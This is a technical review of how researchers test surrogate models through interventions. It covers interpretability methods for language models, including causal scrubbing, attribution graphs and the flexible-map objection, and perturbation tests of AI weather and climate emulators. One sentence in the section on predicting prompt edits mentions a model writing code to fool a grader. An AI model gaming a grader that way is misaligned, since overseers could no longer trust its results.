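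An account may also fit some layers and not others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares five accounts of each layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model trained for this study to add three numbers. In one account the layer has added nothing, in three it has added two of the numbers (a different pair in each), and in the last it has added all three.

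### Values spread across many units

Networks often spread a value across many units, so swapping whole units can fail even when the account is right. Suppose one unit holds s + t and another holds s − t, and the account has a variable s. In one run the units hold 5 and 1, so s = 3 and t = 2. In another they hold 10 and 4, so s = 7 and t = 3. Copying either unit alone from the second run into the first would change both s and t. To copy only s, the experimenter has to keep t at 2 and set the units to 7 + 2 = 9 and 7 − 2 = 5.

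Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. It keeps the network fixed and adjusts a rotation of the units' values until swapping one of the rotated values produces the account's predictions as often as possible. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that receives two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious account is that the network checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Researchers couldn't match the account's variables to sets of units, but they could match them to rotated values.

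The rotation complicates the test because the researcher is testing the account and the map together. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement after interventions is not enough to establish where in the network each variable is. The map must also assign each variable a separate block of values.

### Ablation and causal scrubbing

In an ablation test, the experimenter removes part of a network and checks whether the network still shows the behaviour. If, according to an account, only three of a network's twenty parts matter for a task, removing the other seventeen should make little difference. The simplest way to remove a part is to set its output to zero. But the part may never normally output zero, so the network could fail just because the value is unusual. Researchers can reduce this problem by resampling, which means replacing the output with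 one recorded on another input.

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues test whole accounts by resampling. As their organisation, Redwood Research, summarises the idea, an account determines which internal values one can resample without affecting the network's behaviour. In the addition example, the account implies that L depends only on x + y. When the input is (1, 2, 3), the experimenter can therefore replace the values at L with those from any input whose first two digits add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8), and the output should still be 6. If L really held the sum of all three digits, the output would become 11.

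This replacement would also leave the output at 6 if the network didn't use L at all. Causal scrubbing therefore also resamples the parts that are irrelevant according to the account, using inputs chosen at random. If the network's behaviour depends on one of those parts, its performance drops. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after all the replacements. Redwood applied the method to a small language model's ability to continue a repeated sequence, and to a network that checks whether brackets are balanced.

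The result of an intervention test can depend on how the test treats the parts of the network outside the account. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post on the internal circuits of a toy network, compares several subcircuits that might explain the network's behaviour. When the experimenters swapped a subcircuit's own values between two runs, several candidates scored perfectly. When they swapped the values of everything outside the subcircuit, one candidate scored higher than the rest. This agrees with the finding by Méloux and colleagues that interventions must cover the omitted variables too. However, versions of the highest-scoring subcircuit with different connections between the same units all scored the same.

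Published accounts of how language models work have had mixed results when tested. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on that circuit in particular, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Circuits that researchers had built into a model met these criteria, but those they had discovered in trained models met them only to varying degrees.

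### Simplified models that fail on new data

Researchers can simplify the network's internal values and study what remains, instead of writing an account by hand. They often keep only the few directions in which the values vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether networks simplified this way still behave like the originals on new kinds of input.

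In one experiment, small transformers were trained on strings of brackets such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained networks appeared to do this by computing the nesting depth of each position and then attending to the most recent bracket at the right depth.

The group then reduced the values that determine attention to as few as four numbers per position. On strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, the simplified network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The simplified values seem to have lost finer detail and kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even,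 which distinguishes a depth of 3 from 4 but not from 5.

A different simplification put all the attention on the position with the highest score, whereas the original also gave some weight to other positions. This version matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than those in training. The original got about 75% of those predictions right, and the simplified version was slightly more accurate, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy on those strings.

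The group found a similar gap in larger transformers trained on Java code. When they simplified one attention component at a time, the simplified and original networks agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for an attention component that copies words from earlier in the code. With that component simplified, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. They found no such gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

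A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), helps explain these results. In one of its experiments, a network computes an easy feature of the input and a hard one. A simplified version that keeps only the two directions in which the network's internal values vary most still identifies the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stays at chance until it keeps at least four directions. A direction in which values vary little can therefore still be essential to the network's behaviour. These networks are tiny by current standards, but the same problem could occur whenever researchers choose which directions to keep by how much the values vary along them.

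### Replacement models and attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied a more elaborate simplification to much larger networks by building a "replacement model". A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and blocks of units that process each position separately. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so the group replaced the blocks with millions of "features". They trained the features to reproduce the blocks' outputs, with a penalty that keeps most of them inactive at any one time. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts.

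For an 18-layer language model, the largest surrogate had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its top prediction for the next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The test left out the easiest cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a surrogate that disagrees with the original this often is not much use for explaining a particular answer.

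The group therefore makes a corrected version, called a "local replacement model", for each prompt it studies. This version keeps the original's attention pattern fixed and adds back whatever the features fail to reproduce, so its output on that prompt matches the original's exactly. One could correct any surrogate this way, however wrong it is. If a surrogate gives 90 where the network gives 95, adding 5 makes them agree. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the exact match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. To check, they keep the correction fixed, change something inside both models and compare the effects.

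An attribution graph, drawn from the local replacement model, is a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the output. The strength of each arrow is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second. For example, a feature with an activity of 2 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the next feature, which adds up all its inputs. Removing the least influential features makes the graph about ten times smaller but loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

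One of their graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One path uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the answer ends in 5, while other paths estimate its approximate size, and together they give 95. To test this, the group reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6 in the original model. This suppressed the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, as the graph predicted, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

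The experiment is good evidence that there are separate paths for size and last digit, but the graph didn't predict the new answers. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but the same reasoning fails when the group suppressed the features for a number ending in 9. The model answered 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The researchers warn against reading much into these numbers.

In broader checks, they compared the influence between pairs of features estimated from the graph with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature on the later one. The rank correlation was 0.72. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, meaning their directions were about 37 degrees apart. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged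 even more than their directions.

Replacement models with more features matched the original model's outputs more often, but there were signs that they responded slightly less faithfully to interventions. Choosing a replacement model by how often its outputs match could therefore favour one that is worse at predicting the effects of interventions.

Ameisen and colleagues also give an example of how a replacement model's mechanism might differ from the original model's. To complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement model built separately for each layer used a chain of features in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforced each other. In their preferred design, a feature can write to all later layers at once, which reduced the chain to a few features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the original model contains the reinforcing chain, the graph omits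 part of that model's mechanism.

Another limitation is that the graphs take the attention pattern as given. The group also kept it fixed in the perturbation experiments, so those experiments didn't test effects that work by changing where the model attends.

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind later replicated and extended the method. *Circuit-Tracer (2025)* introduced an open library for finding such graphs and intervening on them, and tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

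### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A correct account of a model's behaviour should help someone predict how the model will respond to a different prompt. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to three tools that translate a model's internal activity into something people can read. These tools differ from attribution graphs but serve a similar purpose.

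AI agents first searched for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and investigated its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, a model made a coding error, apparently because the parameter names were misleading. An agent could test this by renaming the parameters and measuring how often the error occurred in 30 new responses. Each investigation included 5 to 15 such experiments.

Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the three tools than with only the transcript. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor.

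Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviours were simple, and that the tools might help more with complex ones, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. The tools may also reveal what a model represents even if they don't help predict its response to an edit. But the model's prompts and answers were a strong baseline in this study, and a tool that can't improve on that baseline has not been shown to reveal the causes of behaviour.

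### Using an open model to explain a closed one

Tests that change a model's internal values require access to them, which companies usually don't give outsiders for their most capable models. Many researchers therefore study open models, whose internal values anyone can inspect, and hope that the results apply to closed ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

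For each yes-or-no question about a passage, the group calculated each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation (r²) between two models' log-odds across many questions. To measure how much the answers depended on each sentence, the group deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. Attribution fidelity is the r² between two models' changes. If deleting a sentence lowers one model's log-odds from 2 to 0.5 and another's from 2 to 1.9, the models agree on the answer, but only the first relies much on that sentence.

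On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the median prediction fidelity was 0.72 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.45. When the group deleted single words, attribution fidelity was 0.17. Across seven test settings and 55 pairs of models, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. According to the abstract in the ICML conference listing, prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" agreement in behaviour.

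The full paper adds the qualification that two models can have high prediction fidelity just because both tend to get the answers right. Suppose both give log-odds of about 4 when the answer is yes and −4 when it is no, plus noise with a variance of 4 that is uncorrelated between the models. With equal numbers of each answer, the total variance is 16 + 4 = 20 and the covariance is 16, so the correlation is 0.8 and r² is 0.64. Among questions whose answer is yes, r² is zero. Attribution fidelity isn't inflated in this way, because each change is the difference between two outputs of the same model on the same question.

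The group therefore also looked at questions with the same correct answer, and at those that both models got right.

| BoolQ questions | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Answer is yes, both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Answer is no, both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap nearly disappears when the correct answer is held constant and reverses when both models are right, so models do not always agree more on answers than on reasons. The results still suggest that high overall prediction fidelity is poor evidence that two models respond alike to changes in the input.

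Similar internal activity was no better as evidence. Open models' average attention patterns agreed closely with one another, with a median r² of 0.90 on BoolQ, but explained almost none of the variation in which sentences mattered (r² of 0.002). Removing a sentence also moved the models' internal values by similar amounts, but how far they moved towards "yes" or "no" often differed.

An open model can still be a useful surrogate for some questions. On 82% of prompts where one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. Chance would give 29%, and choosing by overlap in wording would give 63%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's rate was 47%. Selecting the prompts on which Qwen was most confident didn't raise its success rate.

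These models are no longer the strongest, and the study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they don't give users the necessary probabilities. Deleting a sentence can also produce an odd input. Even if two models rely on the same sentences, they may process them differently, so high attribution fidelity would not show that an account of one model's circuits applies to the other.

### The objection from flexible maps

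A more basic problem with interchange interventions is that a researcher can make a wrong account pass by choosing a convenient map between the account and the network. Suppose one layer of the addition network holds x, y and z in three separate units, and the later layers add them up. To replace the value of x + y for the input (1, 2, 3) with its value for (4, 9, 5), we raise it from 3 to 13. A rotation lets us do this by raising x and y by 5 each, to give (6, 7, 3). The network then outputs 16, as it should if the layer holds x + y. We can also replace x + z in the same way, by raising x and z by 2.5 each to give (3.5, 2, 5.5). The network then outputs 11, as it should if the layer holds x + z. Both accounts get a perfect score, even though the layer hasn't computed either sum.

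*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, rather than just a rotation, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task and is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that different inputs always produce different values in every layer, and that every output is reachable from every layer.

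The proof depends on the fact that each layer's values then identify the input. A flexible enough map can work like a lookup table, identifying the input from the layer's values and assigning the algorithm's variables the values they should have for that input. After a swap, it selects internal values that make the rest of the network produce the required output, so the map performs the computation that the account attributes to the network.

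The group also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a model reads a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi, then completes a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to". The account being tested was that the model detects the order of the names and uses it to choose the other person. With a flexible map, this account reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Flexible maps didn't make every account succeed, since on a different task one of the three accounts stayed near 50% with every map they tried. But a score that an untrained network can match isn't evidence of what a model learned in training.

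One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. On the sentence task, the linear map's score for the largest model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. But restricting the maps this way assumes that networks store information linearly, and the test provides no way to check that. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, although in 2025 they knew of no variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues report that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can partly learn the task.

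Researchers could also fix the map before testing the account. Dyer and colleagues did this for their epidemic surrogate by deciding in advance to count the people in each state. Anthropic trained its features to reproduce a network's internal values, not to make any particular account succeed. The objection is therefore weaker against those tests. When researchers have to learn the map, fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network gives a useful baseline.

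Testing on new inputs is probably the best defence. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. The maps that scored high on held-out sentences with names reused from training scored low on sentences with entirely new names, a problem the ordinary held-out test had missed.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, under a permissive definition, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who raised the same problem for loose definitions of when a physical system carries out a computation. But they argue that an account explains a network only if it helps predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, a child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by checking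 each pair separately should also manage pairs of arrows.

Huang and colleagues (2025) did something similar with language models, using only linear maps. They found that locating a variable inside a model helped predict whether the model would answer correctly when the task changed, for example when a question about whether a price falls between two numbers gave the price in Turkish lira.

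## Idealised perturbation experiments on weather and climate emulators

Researchers can change one value inside a neural network and run it again, but they can't do this with the atmosphere. They can easily perturb an emulator, a surrogate trained to reproduce the weather or climate, but it is hard to know how the emulator should respond. They have to compare its response with theory, the historical record, or physics-based models that have errors of their own.

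By 2023 several weather emulators could forecast as accurately as government weather centres. The emulators' scores didn't show whether they had learned how the atmosphere works or only which weather patterns tend to follow which.

### Four perturbations of Pangu-Weather

*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) tests Pangu-Weather, a transformer that predicts global weather up to 24 hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by taking its own predictions as input. The model was trained on data from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

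They wanted to add a small disturbance to average conditions and watch it spread. But no real day is average, and Pangu-Weather starts turning an average winter day into something else at the first step, which would hide the effect of the disturbance. They therefore ran the model for one step from the average state x̄, recorded how far it drifted, and subtracted that drift at every step of the experiment:

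x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

Here N is Pangu-Weather, x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at step t, and f is an optional steady push. If the atmosphere starts at x̄ and there is no push, the two N(x̄) terms cancel and the state never changes. If the average temperature at some place is 10 degrees and the model turns it into 10.3, the correction subtracts 0.3 at every step. If a disturbance then makes the model predict 11.5, the corrected value is 11.2, and the whole 1.2-degree departure from the average is due to the disturbance.

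In all four of Hakim and Masanam's experiments with Pangu-Weather, a local disturbance spread outwards from its source. They had expected it to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the model's training enforces the limited speed at which disturbances spread in the real atmosphere.

The first experiment steadily heated the air over the tropics around Indonesia by 0.1 degrees a day. Near the surface, winds converged along the equator and rotating circulations formed on either side of it, a pattern that theorists had derived from simplified equations decades earlier. Waves also spread towards both poles and grew for 20 days. They were larger in the northern hemisphere, where it was winter.

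The second disturbance was the kind of dip in air pressure that often precedes a storm, placed a few kilometres above the western North Pacific. Within two days a storm formed at the surface to the east of the dip, and smaller storms followed to the west. Under average summer conditions instead, the storms were much weaker and the smallest kind did not appear, as in the real Pacific.

In the third experiment, Hakim and Masanam kept the pressure dip at one altitude but removed the winds and temperatures that normally go with it. Outside the tropics, wind usually blows around an area of low pressure rather than into it, because the Earth's rotation deflects it. After one hour, air was flowing into the dip at about 5 metres per second. By three hours it had reached 10 metres per second and begun to turn clockwise, and by six hours it was blowing almost entirely around the dip. This timing is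 about right, since a Foucault pendulum at that latitude takes roughly nine hours to make a quarter turn. Hakim and Masanam think an ordinary physics-based model probably couldn't run this experiment without modification, because such an unbalanced start causes rapid oscillations.

The fourth experiment placed an area of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic in late summer and varied its strength. Disturbances with pressure less than about 5 hectopascals below average did not intensify. Stronger ones quickly grew into hurricanes, and the strongest took more northerly tracks, as theory predicts. The researchers then set the humidity to zero for one of the fast-growing disturbances, and it rapidly decayed. Real hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, a process that Pangu-Weather does not explicitly represent.

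The humidity experiment is perhaps the best evidence of the four, because it removes a known cause while leaving the rest of the disturbance in place. A model that had learned only that strong lows in this region tend to grow would still have produced a hurricane. However, completely dry air over a tropical ocean is unlike anything in the training data, and the model might let the storm fade in response to many strange inputs. Lowering the humidity in stages would be a better test.

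Hakim and Masanam describe the agreement as qualitative. They chose the experiments subjectively and did not run a physics-based model alongside, so their results don't show whether 5 hPa is the right threshold. They present the work as a reason to compare emulators with physics-based models, and suggest using emulators to screen many hypotheses before testing a few on a physics-based model, which takes more computation.

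### A perturbation that grows in two models

Other researchers took up the approach. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (2024) calls for more idealised tests and reports one on SFNO, a type of neural network that several climate emulators also use. The test, long standard for physics-based models, starts with a small disturbance that should grow into a chain of storms. SFNO remained stable and gave roughly the expected result, even though the starting conditions were outside the range of its training data.

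*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) compares the AI weather model FuXi with WRF, a widely used physics-based model. The researchers searched for the small change in starting conditions that would most disrupt FuXi's forecast of a tropical cyclone, then made the same change in WRF. In both models, this change grew more than the other perturbations they tried and developed into a similar wave stretching from the tropics to the mid-latitudes.

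This is a demanding test, because a search for the most disruptive input to a neural network can easily find one that exploits a quirk of the network. If a perturbation exploited a quirk of FuXi, there would be no particular reason to expect it to grow in WRF.

### Warming the ocean one patch at a time

Climate emulators have to respond correctly over decades as well as days. One important response is how much energy the Earth loses to space as the ocean warms. Climate scientists write the energy budget at the top of the atmosphere as

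N = F + R,

where N is the net energy flowing in, F is the push from outside causes such as added carbon dioxide, and R is the change in radiation caused by surface warming. Satellites have measured N since 2000, but nobody can measure R separately. R depends on where the ocean warms as well as on how much, so scientists estimate it by warming parts of the ocean in a model.

*Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes, 2025) reports idealised perturbation experiments on three versions of the Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), which predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and the sea surface temperature. ACE2-ERA5 was trained on the ERA5 record, while ACE-EAM and ACE-FV3 were trained on output from physics-based simulators in which the ocean repeated the same seasonal cycle every year.

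The experiment covered the world's oceans with 109 overlapping patches. For each patch, the ACE2 emulator was run once with the water up to 2 kelvin (K) warmer than usual and once with it up to 2 K cooler. The change was greatest at the centre of the patch and faded to nothing at the edges. Each run lasted 12 simulated years, so the experiment took 2 × 109 × 12 = 2,616 simulated years in total. The first two years of each run were discarded. ACE2 needs only a few minutes for each simulated year.

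The result is a Green's function, a map of how the global radiation responds to warming at each point of the ocean. If patch p changes the global radiation by ΔR_p and raises the average temperature of the whole ice-free ocean by ⟨T_p⟩, the sensitivity for that patch is ΔR_p/⟨T_p⟩. Patches overlap, so the sensitivity at a point j is an average over the patches that cover it, weighted by T_p,j, the amount each of them warms that point:

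S_j = Σ_p T_p,j (ΔR_p/⟨T_p⟩) / Σ_p T_p,j.

For example, if a patch raises the ocean's average temperature by 0.016 K and the Earth then loses an extra 0.16 watts per square metre, the sensitivity is −10 watts per square metre per kelvin.

The map from ACE2-ERA5 closely resembled the average map from five physics-based models, though its local effects were weaker. Warming the tropical western Pacific made the Earth lose more energy, while warming the subtropical eastern Pacific made it lose less. Physicists can explain both effects. Warmer water in the east reduces the low clouds that reflect sunlight. Warmer water in the west heats the upper air, and this warmth spreads eastwards and makes the air above those low clouds more stable, so the clouds grow. ERA5 contains no experiments of this kind and does not use satellite measurements of the energy budget, so the emulator could not have copied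 the map from its training data.

A Green's function can also be used to estimate R for any pattern of warming, by multiplying the warming at each point by the sensitivity there and adding up the results:

R ≈ Σ_j a_j S_j T_j,

where a_j is the point's share of the ocean's area and T_j its warming. Van Loon and colleagues applied this formula to observed ocean temperatures from 1870 to 2020. As the planet warmed, it should have lost more energy to space, so R should have become more negative. The estimate from ACE2-ERA5 showed no such trend.

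ACE-FV3's map, by contrast, was noisy and had the wrong sign in places, including the subtropical eastern Pacific, yet its estimate of R over the historical period was similar to those of the physics-based models. Van Loon and colleagues suggest that errors in different parts of the map cancelled out.

Suppose an ocean has two halves, where warming the west by 1 K changes the radiation by −3 and warming the east by 1 K changes it by +1. A surrogate that swaps these two numbers still gives the correct total of −2 when both halves warm by 1 K, but if only the west warms, it gives +1 instead of −3. The historical record contains only one sequence of warming patterns, so reproducing its trend is weak evidence that a surrogate has learned the effect of warming each region.

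ACE2-ERA5's failure is also hard to interpret, because part of it may come from the method, which adds up the effects of patches and so assumes that cooling a patch has the opposite effect to warming it. But estimates of R based only on warm patches mostly fell over the historical period, while those based only on cool patches mostly rose, including in the physics-based models. With patches warmed by 4 K, ACE2-ERA5's estimate looked more realistic. However, Van Loon and colleagues also ran the emulator directly with historical ocean temperatures, and it failed to reproduce ERA5's year-to-year radiation even for years in its training data. ERA5 itself has the wrong trend in N, so an emulator that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would also get that trend wrong.

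### The same patches in the emulator and its simulator

Van Loon and colleagues had no correct answer for each patch, so they couldn't tell how much of the error came from the emulator. Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, got those answers by running the patches in both an emulator and the simulator it had learned from. The simulator was EAMv3, the atmospheric part of the US Department of Energy's climate model E3SMv3. They trained a new version of ACE2 on a single EAMv3 run that used the ocean temperatures of 1970 to 2020. Running all the patches took the equivalent of 331 days on eight computing nodes with the simulator, and 2.3 days on one graphics processor with the emulator.

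For three patches examined closely, the emulator reproduced the simulator's map of where radiation increased and decreased. Its local errors were mostly below 5 watts per square metre for two of the patches and reached 10 for the third, in the tropical western Pacific. The increases and decreases nearly cancelled, so the global average changed by less than 0.5 in each case. The emulator's error in that average was small for two patches but 0.4 for the western Pacific, which is large compared with the change in the average.

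A further problem is that global radiation varies from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 watts per square metre, even if nobody perturbs the ocean. A typical tropical patch changes the ocean's average temperature by 0.016 K in each direction, or 0.032 K between the warm and cool runs. With ten years of each, the uncertainty in the sensitivity is

0.2 × √(2/10) / 0.032 ≈ 3 watts per square metre per kelvin.

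The emulator and the simulator each have this uncertainty, so the uncertainty in the difference between them is √2 times as large, or about 4. Wu and colleagues therefore count a difference as an error only if it exceeds 8. The difference exceeded 8 for many tropical patches and was largest in the northeastern Pacific. The two maps had a correlation of 0.53. Noise would keep the correlation below 1 even for a perfect emulator, and a second set of simulator runs would have shown how far below.

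The new emulator did reproduce the historical trend in radiation, unlike ACE2-ERA5.

| Emulator | Learned from | Sensitivity map | Historical trend in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2-ERA5 | Reconstruction of past weather | Resembles physics-based models | Missing |
| ACE-EAM | Simulator with a repeating year | Resembles physics-based models | Slight, in the last two decades only |
| ACE-FV3 | Simulator with a repeating year | Noisy, with some wrong signs | Plausible |
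| ACE2 trained on EAMv3 | Simulator with historical oceans | Correlation of 0.53 with its own simulator | Close to its own simulator |

In the last row, as in the ACE-FV3 result, a map with substantial errors gives about the right total. The trend is also the easier test, because the emulator learned from a run with the same 51 years of ocean temperatures.

Wu and colleagues do not yet recommend replacing the simulator with the emulator in this kind of experiment. They suspect that 51 years contain too few patterns of ocean temperature for the emulator to learn the effect of every patch. Training it on the patch experiments themselves might help, but could require as many simulator runs as the emulator is supposed to save.

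### Warmer oceans and fixed carbon dioxide

A simpler perturbation is to warm the whole ocean equally. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) raised the sea surface temperature everywhere by 2 K and by 4 K and compared the responses of eight AI climate models from six groups, all trained on ERA5. Physics-based models roughly agree that the air over the ocean should warm about as much as the water, and that the land should warm more.

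| Models | Air over the ocean | Land |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Warms about as much as the water | Warms more than the ocean |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Warms | Warms, but no more than the ocean |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle1.3, MD-1.5 | Warms too little | Cools |

NeuralGCM-HRD has an advantage because it uses physical equations for large-scale air movements and a neural network for the rest. But DLESyM, which is not built around such equations, also produced results fairly close to those of GFDL-CM4, the physics-based model in the comparison.

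These differences could have been anticipated from the models' warming trends but not from their average errors, since most of the AI models had matched the historical climate more closely than GFDL-CM4 did. The three models that cooled the land were the same three that had underestimated the warming of 2015 to 2024, a decade the developers had kept out of the training data. A held-out test can therefore be informative about a mechanism if the held-out period includes enough of the relevant change. Henn and colleagues add that some of the differences may come from how each model fills in sea surface temperature over land, where there is none. If so, the cooling could be partly due to a fault in how a model receives its input.

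The comparison did not allow models to use carbon dioxide concentration as an input, because it has risen so steadily that a model can use it as a clock and learn when particular events happened instead of what caused them. The original ACE2-ERA5 does use carbon dioxide, and it reproduces historical warming well. In *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) repeated a test of how it does so. They held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level but let the ocean and sea ice change as they did historically. Most of the surface warming should have remained, because the ocean still warmed. In the emulator, much of it disappeared, especially over land and near the poles.

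This may partly explain why ACE2-ERA5 missed the trend in radiation. The patch experiments change only the ocean, and an emulator that ties atmospheric warming to carbon dioxide will respond too weakly to a warmer ocean. Wu and colleagues trained their emulator on a simulator run with constant carbon dioxide, so it could not have learned this link. But the two emulators were also trained on different radiation data, so the comparison is inconclusive.

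The obvious remedy is to train on simulations in which carbon dioxide and the ocean vary independently. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), one later version of ACE2 learned partly from such simulations. No such data exist for the real atmosphere, so Yao and colleagues propose using known physics instead. They always give the network the same carbon dioxide level s₀, and add the effect of the true level s separately:

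prediction = G(x, s₀, z) + Γ(s₀, s).

Here G is the network, x is the state of the atmosphere, z is the other inputs, such as ocean temperature, and Γ is the immediate effect of carbon dioxide on the atmosphere according to the physics of radiation. The network is then retrained briefly on the original data so that it learns to attribute the rest of the warming to the ocean.

In a simulator, where the answers could be checked, this reduced the error by 18% after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide and by 32% when carbon dioxide varied at random. For a milder change, the error was slightly larger than before. In the version trained on ERA5, fixing carbon dioxide no longer removed most of the warming. The ERA5 result is weaker evidence than the simulator results because the network no longer receives the true level of carbon dioxide, and fixing the level can affect the prediction only through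 Γ.

### Impulse responses

Each of these experiments tests one kind of change, and there are infinitely many others. Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, argues that for small changes a single set of measurements is enough. The experimenter gives one variable x_j a brief push at time 0 and measures the average effect on another variable x_k at each later time t:

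R_kj(t) = δ⟨A(x_k(t))⟩ / δx_j(0), as the push δx_j(0) shrinks towards zero.

Falasca calls this the impulse response operator. This R is not the radiation R of the energy budget. A is the quantity of interest, such as x_k itself or, for the variance, its squared distance from its average. The angle brackets mean an average over many runs, which is necessary because two single runs of a chaotic system soon drift apart regardless of the push. Falasca takes 100,000 or more starting states, runs the model from each with and without pushing a variable by 1% of its usual variation, and averages the differences.

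A steady or changing force f amounts to a series of small pushes, each with its own fading effect. Their total effect is

δ⟨A(x_k(t))⟩ = Σ_j ∫₀ᵗ R_kj(τ) f_j(t − τ) dτ.

Suppose a push of 1 has an effect of 1 on the same day, 0.5 the next day and 0.25 the day after. Pushing by 0.1 every day then gives a total effect of 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.175 on the third day. An emulator with the right impulse responses will therefore give the right response to any small force, whatever its timing. The ocean patch experiments use the same principle but add up effects from different places. Falasca warns that changes of several kelvin may be too large for this kind of addition, which would fit the difference Van Loon and colleagues found between warm and cool patches.

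### A correct average with the wrong spread

Falasca tried this on a simple three-equation model of how slow and fast motions interact in the atmosphere. A neural emulator trained on ten million time steps of all three variables reproduced the responses of both the average and the variance fairly accurately. A simpler linear emulator got the average's response roughly right, but perturbing it never changed the variance.

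The variance matters because two emulators can predict the same average response but different extremes. Suppose the next value of x is 0.5x plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in one emulator and 1 + 0.5x in the other. If someone raises x from 0 to 1, the average of the next value rises from 0 to 0.5 in both. The variance stays at 1 in the first emulator but rises from 1 to 2.25 in the second, which makes very high values much more common. An emulator could therefore predict the rise in average temperature correctly but still get the change in the number of heatwaves wrong.

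Falasca trained emulators on only the slow variable of a three-variable system. Two of the emulators used the same rule for the average but different noise, which was constant in one and depended on the state in the other. Their average responses were similar, but the emulator with constant noise missed the change in variance, while the other captured its general shape.

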